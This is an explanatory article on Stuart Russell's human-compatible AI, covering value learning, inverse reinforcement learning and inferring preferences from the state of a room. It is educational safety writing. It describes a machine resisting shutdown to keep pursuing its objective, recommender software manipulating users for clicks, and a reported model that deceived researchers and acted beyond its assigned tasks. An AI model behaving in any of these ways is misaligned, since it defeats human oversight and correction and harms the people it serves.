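# Human-compatible AI: learning human values from behaviour and from what people leave in the world

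## What is human-compatible AI, and why should a machine have to learn what people value?

Human-compatible AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from evidence, above all from what people do. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who explained the approach for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell also wrote the field's most widely used textbook, with Peter Norvig, so the criticism of AI that motivates the approach comes from inside the field. The evidence includes people's choices and also their artefacts, which are things they have made or arranged that remain afterwards, such as a tidy room, a statute or a folder of old email. Getting a machine to infer what people want or value from such evidence is called value learning.

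### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People give the machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. In a route planner, for example, the driver supplies a destination, the designer has chosen to minimise travel time, and the program searches for the fastest route. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. He finds the same pattern outside AI, where control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility.

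In machine learning, the objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. A parent's star chart is a simple example, with one star for brushing teeth and one taken away for hitting a sister. A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action ("if it rains, take the bus; if not, walk four days out of five"). A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions over time, such as waking to an alarm, pressing snooze, showering and missing the bus. In reinforcement learning, a machine uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible along its trajectories.

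Even the star chart can go wrong, because a child can earn extra stars by unmaking the bed and making it again, which is not what the parent intended.

### Why writing the objective down goes wrong

Russell's objection is that people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue what they did write down, including any mistakes and gaps. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, then watched his food, drink and family turn to metal. His wish was clear, but it left out everything he took for granted.

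The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry in 1960. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt need to be certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell put this passage beside the Midas story in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from January 2017. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, applies the story to a carelessly worded prompt to an advanced AI system.

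Ordinary engineering goals can also go wrong when a machine follows them literally. Most people would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that this leaves out a lot, since a very safe car goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. A programmer can add a rule about plastic bags, but the list of rules has no natural end, and each one also needs a weight. Few people could say, even for themselves, how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one hard jolt.

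A rough objective is good enough for a weak machine, because its designer can foresee nearly everything it might do. Russell's example, as reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), is a robot that can only roll around a laboratory, obeying commands such as "go to the lift". A machine that can do more has more ways to satisfy its objective that nobody thought to rule out. It also has more means of protecting that objective from the people who might correct it. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources. The 2017 slides give the example of fetching coffee, which a machine can't do once it has been switched off. Russell therefore expects a sufficiently capable machine to resist interference, even without malice or a desire to survive.

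Russell's recurring real-world example is the software that selects what people see on social media. Companies typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. The software can get more clicks by learning what the user likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, and a reward function that counts clicks rewards both. This follows from the objective itself, but whether the software has changed people on a large scale is an empirical question, and Russell's evidence for it is thin. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and the source he cites for the manipulation is a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote.

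The standard model is still useful for tasks where people can state in full what they want, and Russell keeps it as a special case. A chess program's objective, for example, is complete and correct, at least while the program can only move pieces. In his account, the mistake was to take a definition of intelligence that suits people and apply it to machines. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their own objectives, but a machine has no such claim to objectives of its own. It should pursue our objectives, which exist in us and not in the machine.

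### Three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out the alternative in three principles. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Russell intends them for researchers and developers, not as rules to program into robots like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws.

"The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Formally, these preferences rank entire possible futures, including gambles between them, so they cover far more than tastes. Because this is the machine's only objective, it has no interests of its own to weigh against those preferences.

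"The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Sometimes this uncertainty doesn't change what the machine does, because it can just act on its best guess. Suppose a household machine is ordering dinner for a guest and puts the chance that the guest likes fish at 60%. Fish is worth +10 to a guest who likes it and −10 to one who does not, while soup is worth +1 to any guest. The expected value of fish is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so the machine orders fish, as it would if it had been told that fish is worth 2 and soup is worth 1.

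If the machine telephones the guest first, then with probability 0.6 it learns that fish is welcome and scores 10. Otherwise it orders soup and scores 1. The average rises to 6.4, so the call is worth making as long as it lowers the score by less than 4.4. A machine with the fixed objective has no reason to call. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty about the objective changes what a machine should do whenever more evidence about the objective can still arrive. He therefore sees the flow of information about preferences from people to machines, while the machines are running, as the main difference between the two models. The same uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

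Russell writes that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." In his earlier slides, from January 2017, he called behaviour the "best" source of information about human "values". The later claim is stronger, because "best" allows for other sources, while "ultimate" means that whatever a machine knows about what people want comes in the end from something people did.

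Russell stopped using the word "values" because readers took it to mean morality. He had meant it in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", as he explains in a passage of his book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. He wanted machines to learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He was not proposing to give machines a moral code of his own choosing.

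### What counts as behaviour

The claim that everything goes back to behaviour would be hard to defend unless behaviour included more than bodily movements and purchases. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artefacts and social structures. On this usage, a person who leaves the thermostat alone has behaved, and so has a parliament that passes a law. Saying what you want is also behaviour, since Russell counts stating a preference, like making a request or giving an order, among the things a person can do to inform the machine.

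Economists distinguish between revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what somebody does. If a shopper buys cow's milk every week, the observer concludes that the shopper prefers it to oat milk. A stated preference is one that the person reports in words, by a rating, or by choosing between options shown to them for that purpose. The same shopper might tick "oat" on a survey. Russell's programme treats the survey answer, like the purchase, as behaviour for the machine to explain, although watching people and asking them have different strengths in practice.

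The method for doing this is Bayesian updating. The machine starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the new probabilities. Suppose the machine starts with a 50% probability that the shopper prefers cow's milk and a 50% probability that the shopper prefers oat milk. It assumes that people who prefer cow's milk buy it on eight trips out of ten, and that people who prefer oat milk buy cow's milk on two trips out of ten, when the oat milk has sold out. After one purchase of cow's milk, the probability that the shopper prefers it is 80%. After two, it is 94%.

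The shopper then ticks "oat" on a survey. The machine assumes that nine in ten people who prefer oat milk would tick "oat", and that three in ten who prefer cow's milk would too, because oat milk sounds healthier. The tick lowers the probability that the shopper prefers cow's milk from 94% to 84%. The machine has combined what the shopper did and what the shopper said in one calculation.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed figures. If oat milk costs twice as much, people who prefer it may also buy cow's milk on eight trips out of ten. The two purchases then give no information about the shopper's preference, so the machine should rely on the survey alone and think it 75% likely that the shopper prefers oat. The conclusion has reversed even though the shopper's behaviour is the same, because the assumption linking behaviour to preference has changed.

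Midas's wish is strong evidence that he would like more gold, but very weak evidence that he would like his dinner to turn to gold, since most people who ask for gold also expect to eat. A machine on the standard model takes the wish as its objective. On Russell's model, the machine treats the wish as a piece of Midas's behaviour, from which it has to infer what he wanted.

Defining behaviour so broadly makes the third principle hard to deny (a brain scan might be an exception), but it also makes the principle give less guidance, because it leaves open which behaviour a machine should trust when behaviours conflict.

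### Doing, wanting, and what one ought to want

A woman who stays up until two in the morning watching videos on a work night may not be doing what she wants, since at eleven she set an alarm and meant to go to sleep. What she would want on reflection could be different again. After thinking about how she will feel the next day, she might decide that she should go to sleep, or that these are the only hours she has to herself and she wants to keep them. And if she drives a school bus, she ought to want to be rested, whatever she decides about the videos.

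A machine can observe only what people do, which may differ from what they want. In Russell's chess example, a player makes a blunder that leads to a forced loss, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality could conclude that the player preferred to lose. To avoid that conclusion, the machine needs some account of how people think and where their thinking fails.

Russell wants machines to learn what people want and, to some extent, what they would want on reflection. He speaks of which *life* a person would prefer, and he told Quanta Magazine that machines could learn "meta-preferences", preferences about which changes in one's own preferences are acceptable. He tries to leave out what people ought to want, and calls "putting in values" "exactly the mistake". A sceptic might doubt that he can leave it out entirely when people's preferences conflict. Russell's own remarks support that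 doubt, because they include moral judgments that the designers would be making. In his reply to Gardels, he says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them, and Quanta Magazine reports his gut feeling that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight.

### From an inverse problem to a research programme

The idea of learning a reward function from behaviour is older than the argument about safety. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. In 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell proposed the reverse, which he called inverse reinforcement learning: observe the behaviour and look for the reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Russell published methods for solving this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2000.

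For more than a decade this had little to do with the dangers of AI. Russell and Norvig had ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, but had reached no firm answer. By 2013 Russell had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He told Quanta Magazine that in 2014, while learning a choral part on the Paris metro on his way to a rehearsal, he realized that the purpose of AI had to do with the overall quality of human experience. That left the problem of how a machine would know what that was. A few months later, at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and saw that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use something like it to find out.

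In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its aim, according to slides from a few months later, was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Also in 2016, Russell and three colleagues published the first formal model in which a machine learns a person's reward function while interacting with that person. This model is now known as an assistance game.

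### "An unattainable goal"

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had fallen short on safety. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had attempted actions beyond the tasks they set it. The case shows a leading developer finding, late in the process, that a model's behaviour was not what it had intended. It is not a clear case of the Midas problem, because the reports describe how the model behaved and do not establish that it was carrying out a written objective too literally.

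Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time", in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, The Information's October 2026 interview with him. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, he also regretted the word "alignment", which he says he first used for this problem in 2014. He said the word leads people to suppose that the only solution is a machine that matches us perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

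Russell's statement in the interview that a machine can never know exactly what people want follows fairly directly from his principle that the machine begins uncertain, though it may sound like a retreat after his decade of work on "provably beneficial" AI. A machine that did know would be a standard-model machine with the right objective inside it, and Russell argues that nobody can supply that objective. The interview arguably goes further than his 2019 wording, "initially uncertain", which could suggest that the uncertainty eventually runs out. If the machine can never be certain, it must stay open to correction for as long as it operates. People's preferences also change, so even a perfect record of what someone wanted in 2022 would be out of date by 2035. The theorem Russell hoped for in his 2017 slides was more modest than perfect alignment, namely that a person is provably better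 off with the robot than without it.

In the interview, Russell criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development. He called instead for compulsory government certification of models before they reach the market, like that required for passenger aircraft, which may not fly until they have passed long trials. He did not suggest that a better design would be enough by itself.

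## How can a machine infer what people want from what they do?

The standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998. Suppose Alice crosses a garden every morning on her way to work. She takes six steps to go round a flowerbed, though walking straight over it would take four. A machine that knows the garden's layout and has watched her route has to work out whether she minds trampling the flowers and, if so, how much.

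### The problem, and why copying is not enough

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Russell's original definition of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine receives a record of what an agent did over time in various circumstances, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. From these it must determine the reward function the agent is optimising.

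Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the places where Alice can stand), a set of actions (the steps she can take), and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 of the same reward now. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer also supplies the reward function R, but in IRL the machine gets Alice's trajectories instead of R.

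A simpler approach is to skip the reward and copy Alice. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe this as behaviour cloning: the machine learns a direct mapping from situations to actions, using the demonstrations as examples of correct answers. Its weakness is that the machine can end up in situations the demonstrator never encountered. A machine that copies Alice learns something like "left at the gate, then along the hedge". If the gardener moves the flowers to the hedge, the machine will walk through them. A machine that has learned the reward, −1 for each step and −4 for trampling, can plan a new route. Ng and Russell therefore called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

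Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, described IRL more modestly in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), as a way of modelling behaviour that assumes the agent is trying to achieve something. Every learning method needs some assumption to generalise from old cases to new ones, and this one works well when it is true and the machine's candidate goals include the right one. If Alice was avoiding a wasps' nest among the flowers, a machine that considers only flowers will wrongly infer that she wants flowerbeds protected, and will protect them elsewhere too.

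### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal, and asked which reward functions would make it so. Suppose that Alice's policy takes action 1 in every state, which is always true after some relabelling. Her policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a better future. The reward in her current state is the same whatever she does next, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows in deriving the result. For every alternative action a, the reward function must satisfy

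(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the transition probabilities for the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, the total discounted reward Alice can expect from there if she keeps to her policy. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ gives the value she can expect after her own action minus the value she can expect after the alternative. The result must be zero or more in every state.

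The garden is simple enough to do this by hand, ignoring the discount. Charge 1 for each step and write c for the cost of trampling the flowers. The detour costs 6 and the shortcut costs 4 + c, so the detour is optimal whenever c is at least 2. A cost of 3 explains what Alice did, and so does a cost of 300. (A reward of zero everywhere also passes the test, because then nothing she does is better or worse than anything else.)

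To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed action is better than the next-best action by the widest margin. They capped the size of the rewards and penalised large ones, which favours simple reward functions with zeros in most states. Linear programming can solve this quickly. In the garden, though, the answer depends more on the researchers' settings than on Alice's behaviour. A cap of 10 with a small penalty gives c = 10, and a large penalty gives c = 2.

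Ng and Russell also covered the more realistic case in which the machine sees only some trajectories rather than the whole policy. The machine guesses a reward function and computes the best policy for it. It then adjusts the guess so that the demonstrations score better than that policy, and repeats.

Inconsistent behaviour causes more trouble. Suppose Alice goes round on four mornings out of five and cuts across on the fifth. If she is always optimal, the two routes must be equally good, so c must be exactly 2, but that doesn't explain why she goes round four times as often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar objection to margin methods, that they require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

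### Matching what the behaviour adds up to

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as a demonstrator without first settling what the demonstrator wants. Both of them could drive, they wrote, but neither could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car:

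R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The expected reward of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's feature counts, the discounted total of each feature along an average trajectory. If the machine's feature counts are close to the demonstrator's, its reward must be close as well, for any weights of bounded size.

In the garden, Alice averages 5.6 steps and 0.2 tramplings a morning. A machine that goes round with probability 0.8 and cuts across with probability 0.2 has the same averages. If one trampling is as bad as c steps, both have an expected total of 5.6 + 0.2c, whatever the value of c.

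Real problems have too many policies to find a match by inspection, so the algorithm works in rounds. It starts a collection with one arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. Each later round repeats these steps, using weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection, until the margin is small enough. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or the machine can mix several.

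The researchers tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, on a highway where their car was faster than all the others. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, as far as the researchers could judge by looking. The learned weights mostly made sense too. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the nasty one. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and hit any car in the way. The weight on collisions was then only 0.009, against 0.81 for being in the middle lane, so the algorithm had distinguished not caring about crashes from wanting them.

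Abbeel and Ng's theorem covers their method's performance but does not guarantee that it will find the correct reward weights. In a second experiment, on a simulated grid with 16,384 squares, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied the demonstrator's actions. This result supports the argument for learning rewards, but the conditions were favourable because the demonstrator was a program acting optimally and the features could express its reward exactly.

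A machine meant to act on Alice's behalf may need to do more than equal her performance in the old garden. Suppose building work lengthens the detour to twelve steps. Going round is now better only if c is more than 8, and matching her averages doesn't establish whether it is. More varied observations can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that demonstrations from environments that work in sufficiently different ways allow what is learned to transfer to new environments, even when the demonstrations do not completely determine the reward.

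### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir's machine gives each possible reward function a prior probability, rather than searching for a single answer, and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, as in the example of the shopper and the milk. To do this, it needs the probability of each action under each reward function. The milk example assumed figures for this, such as eight trips out of ten, but IRL needs a general rule that allows for people's mistakes.

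The usual rule follows from one idea, that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on how much better it is. Write f(x) for the odds of choosing an option that is better by x. If A is better than B by x, and B is better than C by y, then the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. So f(x + y) = f(x)f(y). The only continuous functions that turn sums into products in this way have the form f(x) = exp(βx), where exp means e raised to that power. Making the probabilities add up to one gives

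P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options. An agent that follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. It chooses better options with exponentially higher probability, but not always the best one.

The number β measures how strongly choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best option. In between, the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Ramachandran and Amir call this parameter α and describe it as the degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

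In a long task, an action's immediate reward is a poor measure of how good the action is. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Q*(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally.

Alice makes only one decision, so the rule applies directly to the two routes. Suppose the machine considers just two hypotheses, that trampling costs her 4 and that she does not care, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If she cares, the detour is worth −6 and the shortcut −8. At β = 1 she takes the detour with probability

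exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)) = 0.88.

If she doesn't care, the shortcut is worth −4, and the probability that she takes the detour falls to 0.12. After seeing one detour, the machine calculates the probability that she cares as 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88. After two detours, it rises to 0.98.

At β = 0.1, the same two mornings raise the probability that she cares to 0.55 and then 0.60. A person who chooses this erratically takes the detour 55% of the time if she cares and 45% if she does not, so the machine learns little from seeing it. Each detour multiplies the odds that she cares by exp(2β), and each shortcut divides them by the same amount. The machine would need twenty detours at β = 0.1 to learn as much as it does from two at β = 1.

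A high β carries the opposite risk. At β = 10, if the machine first sees her take a shortcut, it will put the odds against her caring at nearly half a billion to one, even though she may only have been late for the bus. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell said that a machine learns more from people's behaviour if it assumes they are more rational, but can behave quite badly if it overestimates their rationality. He suggested erring towards underestimating it.

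When a problem has many states, the machine can't calculate the probability of every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled reward functions from the distribution instead. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents with built-in flaws. One had stopped learning early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to reporting the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

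They proved that if the machine must act without learning any more, its best policy is the one optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The household machine in the earlier example followed this rule when it ordered fish.

### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) returned to matching feature counts and addressed the problem that many patterns of behaviour, some of them absurd, have the same counts. The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one and driving in circles on that trip.

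They chose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the counts. It shows no preferences beyond those needed for the match. Maximising −ΣP(ζ) log P(ζ) over all trajectories ζ, while holding the expected feature counts fixed, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ),

where f is the feature counts of trajectory ζ and θ contains the reward weights. This is the Boltzmann rule again, now applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. The idea about odds and the idea about evenness lead to the same formula.

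To find the weights, the machine compares the counts it observes with the counts it predicts. If it predicts too much of something, it raises the penalty for it. Suppose it fixes the penalty for a step at 1 and starts with a penalty of c = 2 for trampling the flowers. It then predicts that Alice will trample them on half of all mornings. She does so on one in five, so it raises c to 3.4, where the prediction fits. Unlike the machine that only matched her averages, this one also makes a prediction for the garden with the twelve-step detour, where it predicts that Alice will cut across 99% of the time. That could easily be wrong, for instance if she thinks people simply shouldn't trample flowers. The estimate also depends on the assumed rationality, because taking β to be 0.5 instead of 1 raises c to 4.8.

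The Boltzmann rule can give different predictions when applied to whole trajectories than when applied to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points. Two of the routes begin on the same road, and the third begins on a different one. A driver who follows the rule at each junction is equally likely to choose either first road, so the third route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. When the rule is applied to whole trajectories, each route has a probability of one third.

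The 2008 formula is exact only when each action has one possible result. When results are uncertain, the paper used an approximation that assumed chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 version, the subject of *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), removes this limitation by making each choice depend only on what has already happened. For example, a driver in the model can't choose a road because its lights are going to turn green. The probability of an action becomes exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q is the reward now plus the expected value of what follows. V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions, is a softened maximum of Q.

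### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to learn how people choose routes. They recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The states were the over 300,000 road segments on their map, and the actions were the 900,000 transitions between them. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, noisy or circular, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on 7,403 others. Each model had to predict the route from the starting point and the destination.

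| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann rule at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The comparison with the fastest route matters most because it tests an objective learned from drivers against a fixed one that a designer might have written down. The learned weights predicted noticeably better. The two versions of the Boltzmann rule differ much less, by 1.5 percentage points of distance. Even the best model's predictions were substantially wrong on almost half the trips.

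The companion paper compared learning rewards with copying behaviour, using different features and training on 80% of the routes. The copying models predicted each turn from what drivers had previously done at the same junction. At 55,725 junctions, the best copying model was right 86.2% of the time and the reward model 93.2%. Part of the reward model's lead came from information about traffic and the time of day, but it still scored 91.0% without that information. On whole routes, the reward model matched 82.6% of the distance and the copying models at most 62.5%.

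The copying models became less accurate when they were given a more precise destination. At the finest resolution, their accuracy at junctions fell to 59.3%, because hardly any earlier trips had passed the same junction on the way to the same place. The reward model, by contrast, could apply what it had learned about features such as left turns to any road in the city.

The model could also work in reverse, predicting a driver's destination from part of the trip. With a tenth of the trip complete, its best estimates were off by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for the best rival system.

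All these tests measure prediction. Ziebart and colleagues wrote that the model does not understand that a route is stressful, but learns to imitate drivers' avoidance of such routes. They also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, whereas Russell wants a separate prediction for each person. The team's own survey suggests that shared weights might hide a lot of variation. When they asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route was the favourite of more than eight students, and most changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. Taxi drivers are also at work, carrying passengers, and may drive differently on their days off.

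### IRL on human behaviour in 2025 and 2026

Driving is still a major use, partly because cars leave precise trajectories and engineers understand the environment well. *SocialTraj* (2025) applies the maximum-entropy formula to the vehicles around a self-driving car. It estimates each driver's social value orientation, an angle that represents roughly how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests relative to their own. The system keeps a probability distribution over this angle and updates it as the other car moves, which helps the system predict, for example, whether that driver will let the self-driving car merge.

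Researchers have also moved beyond short lists of hand-picked features. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes methods that learn from video by turning each frame into a list of numbers and rewarding a robot for getting closer to the frame that shows the finished task. Other methods rank demonstrations from worse to better, so the machine can learn what the demonstrators were trying to do even when none of them did it well.

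*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) aims to make simulated traffic realistic. One neural network learns to tell real driving from simulated driving, and the simulated drivers earn reward when it classifies their driving as real. When this network became accurate, the average reward at each moment turned negative, so a simulated car could lose less reward by crashing, which ended the run. The researchers fixed this by adding an adjustable bonus for staying on the road. The learned reward is a training signal for producing lifelike traffic, and it would be a poor guide to what any driver values, since real drivers do not want to crash.

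Other work uses IRL to study human decisions for their own sake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 47 people playing a driving game in which they scored more for going faster, until they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every other car. Most of the methods above assume that people plan all the way to the end of the task. This paper's method lets how far ahead players plan vary with the situation, and tries values between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. Two players with the same reward function can drive quite differently if one looks twice as far ahead, and a machine that assumes they look equally far ahead would attribute the difference to what they want.

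## What does the state of a room reveal about the people who live in it?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of somebody acting, but a machine can also learn from the state of a place without having watched anyone there. If the shortest way to Alice's gate runs across a flowerbed and the flowers are still standing, she has probably been walking round them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They point out that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time, so those people have already partly arranged it as they want it.

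### What an intact vase is evidence of

The idea is most useful for preferences that people forget to mention. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns a point for every dish it serves, and so gains by serving quickly. The reward doesn't penalise it for tracking oil across the furniture or knocking over a cabinet of wine on its way to the table. Its owner wanted clean furniture but didn't think to say so because the furniture was already clean. This resembles what John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the frame problem in 1969, the difficulty of describing everything an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

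In the 2019 paper's main example, a person also named Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to mention it. The robot can predict that walking into the vase will break it, but its reward function doesn't penalise that. However, it can also see that the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

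How probably depends on how long she has been there. Suppose that an indifferent person breaks the vase with probability 0.2 on any given day, and a careful person with probability 0.01. If the robot starts with even odds, Bayes's rule gives

P(careful | vase intact after n days) = 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ).

If the vase is still intact, the probability that Alice is careful is 0.55 after one day, 0.89 after ten and 0.998 after thirty. The robot only has to look once, on the thirtieth day, because a broken vase stays broken, so an intact one must have survived every earlier day. The carpet next to it is much less informative because walking on it leaves no mark, and the room looks the same whether Alice avoids carpets or walks on them without noticing.

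The robot also learns nothing from a vase that nobody walks past. If the vase is in a locked attic, careful and indifferent people both have zero probability of breaking it, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5 however long the attic stays locked.

Shah and Krasheninnikov use effort to explain why some features of an environment reveal more about people's preferences than others. A vase gathers dust whatever its owner wants, so dust is hardly evidence about her preferences. Filling a basket with apples takes work, so a full basket beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wanted apples enough to pick them.

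People are good at inferring what someone was doing from the traces they left, at least in simple cases. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 Americans 23 diagrams of rooms, each with up to three doors, a possible goal in three of the corners, and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which goal the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which one they had used. The researchers' model included the possible paths from each door to each goal, gave efficient paths a higher probability, and assumed that the crumbs could have fallen anywhere along the way. Its predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.94, compared with 0.49 for a simpler statistical model based on distances and the number of doors. Participants knew that the person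 had gone straight to one of the three goals, and a robot in a stranger's living room would know far less.

### Penalising change instead

A simpler remedy is to penalise the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of this kind at DeepMind. At each step the robot receives

r − k × d(current state, baseline state),

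where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable k, the robot will break eggs to make an omelette, which brings a large reward, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

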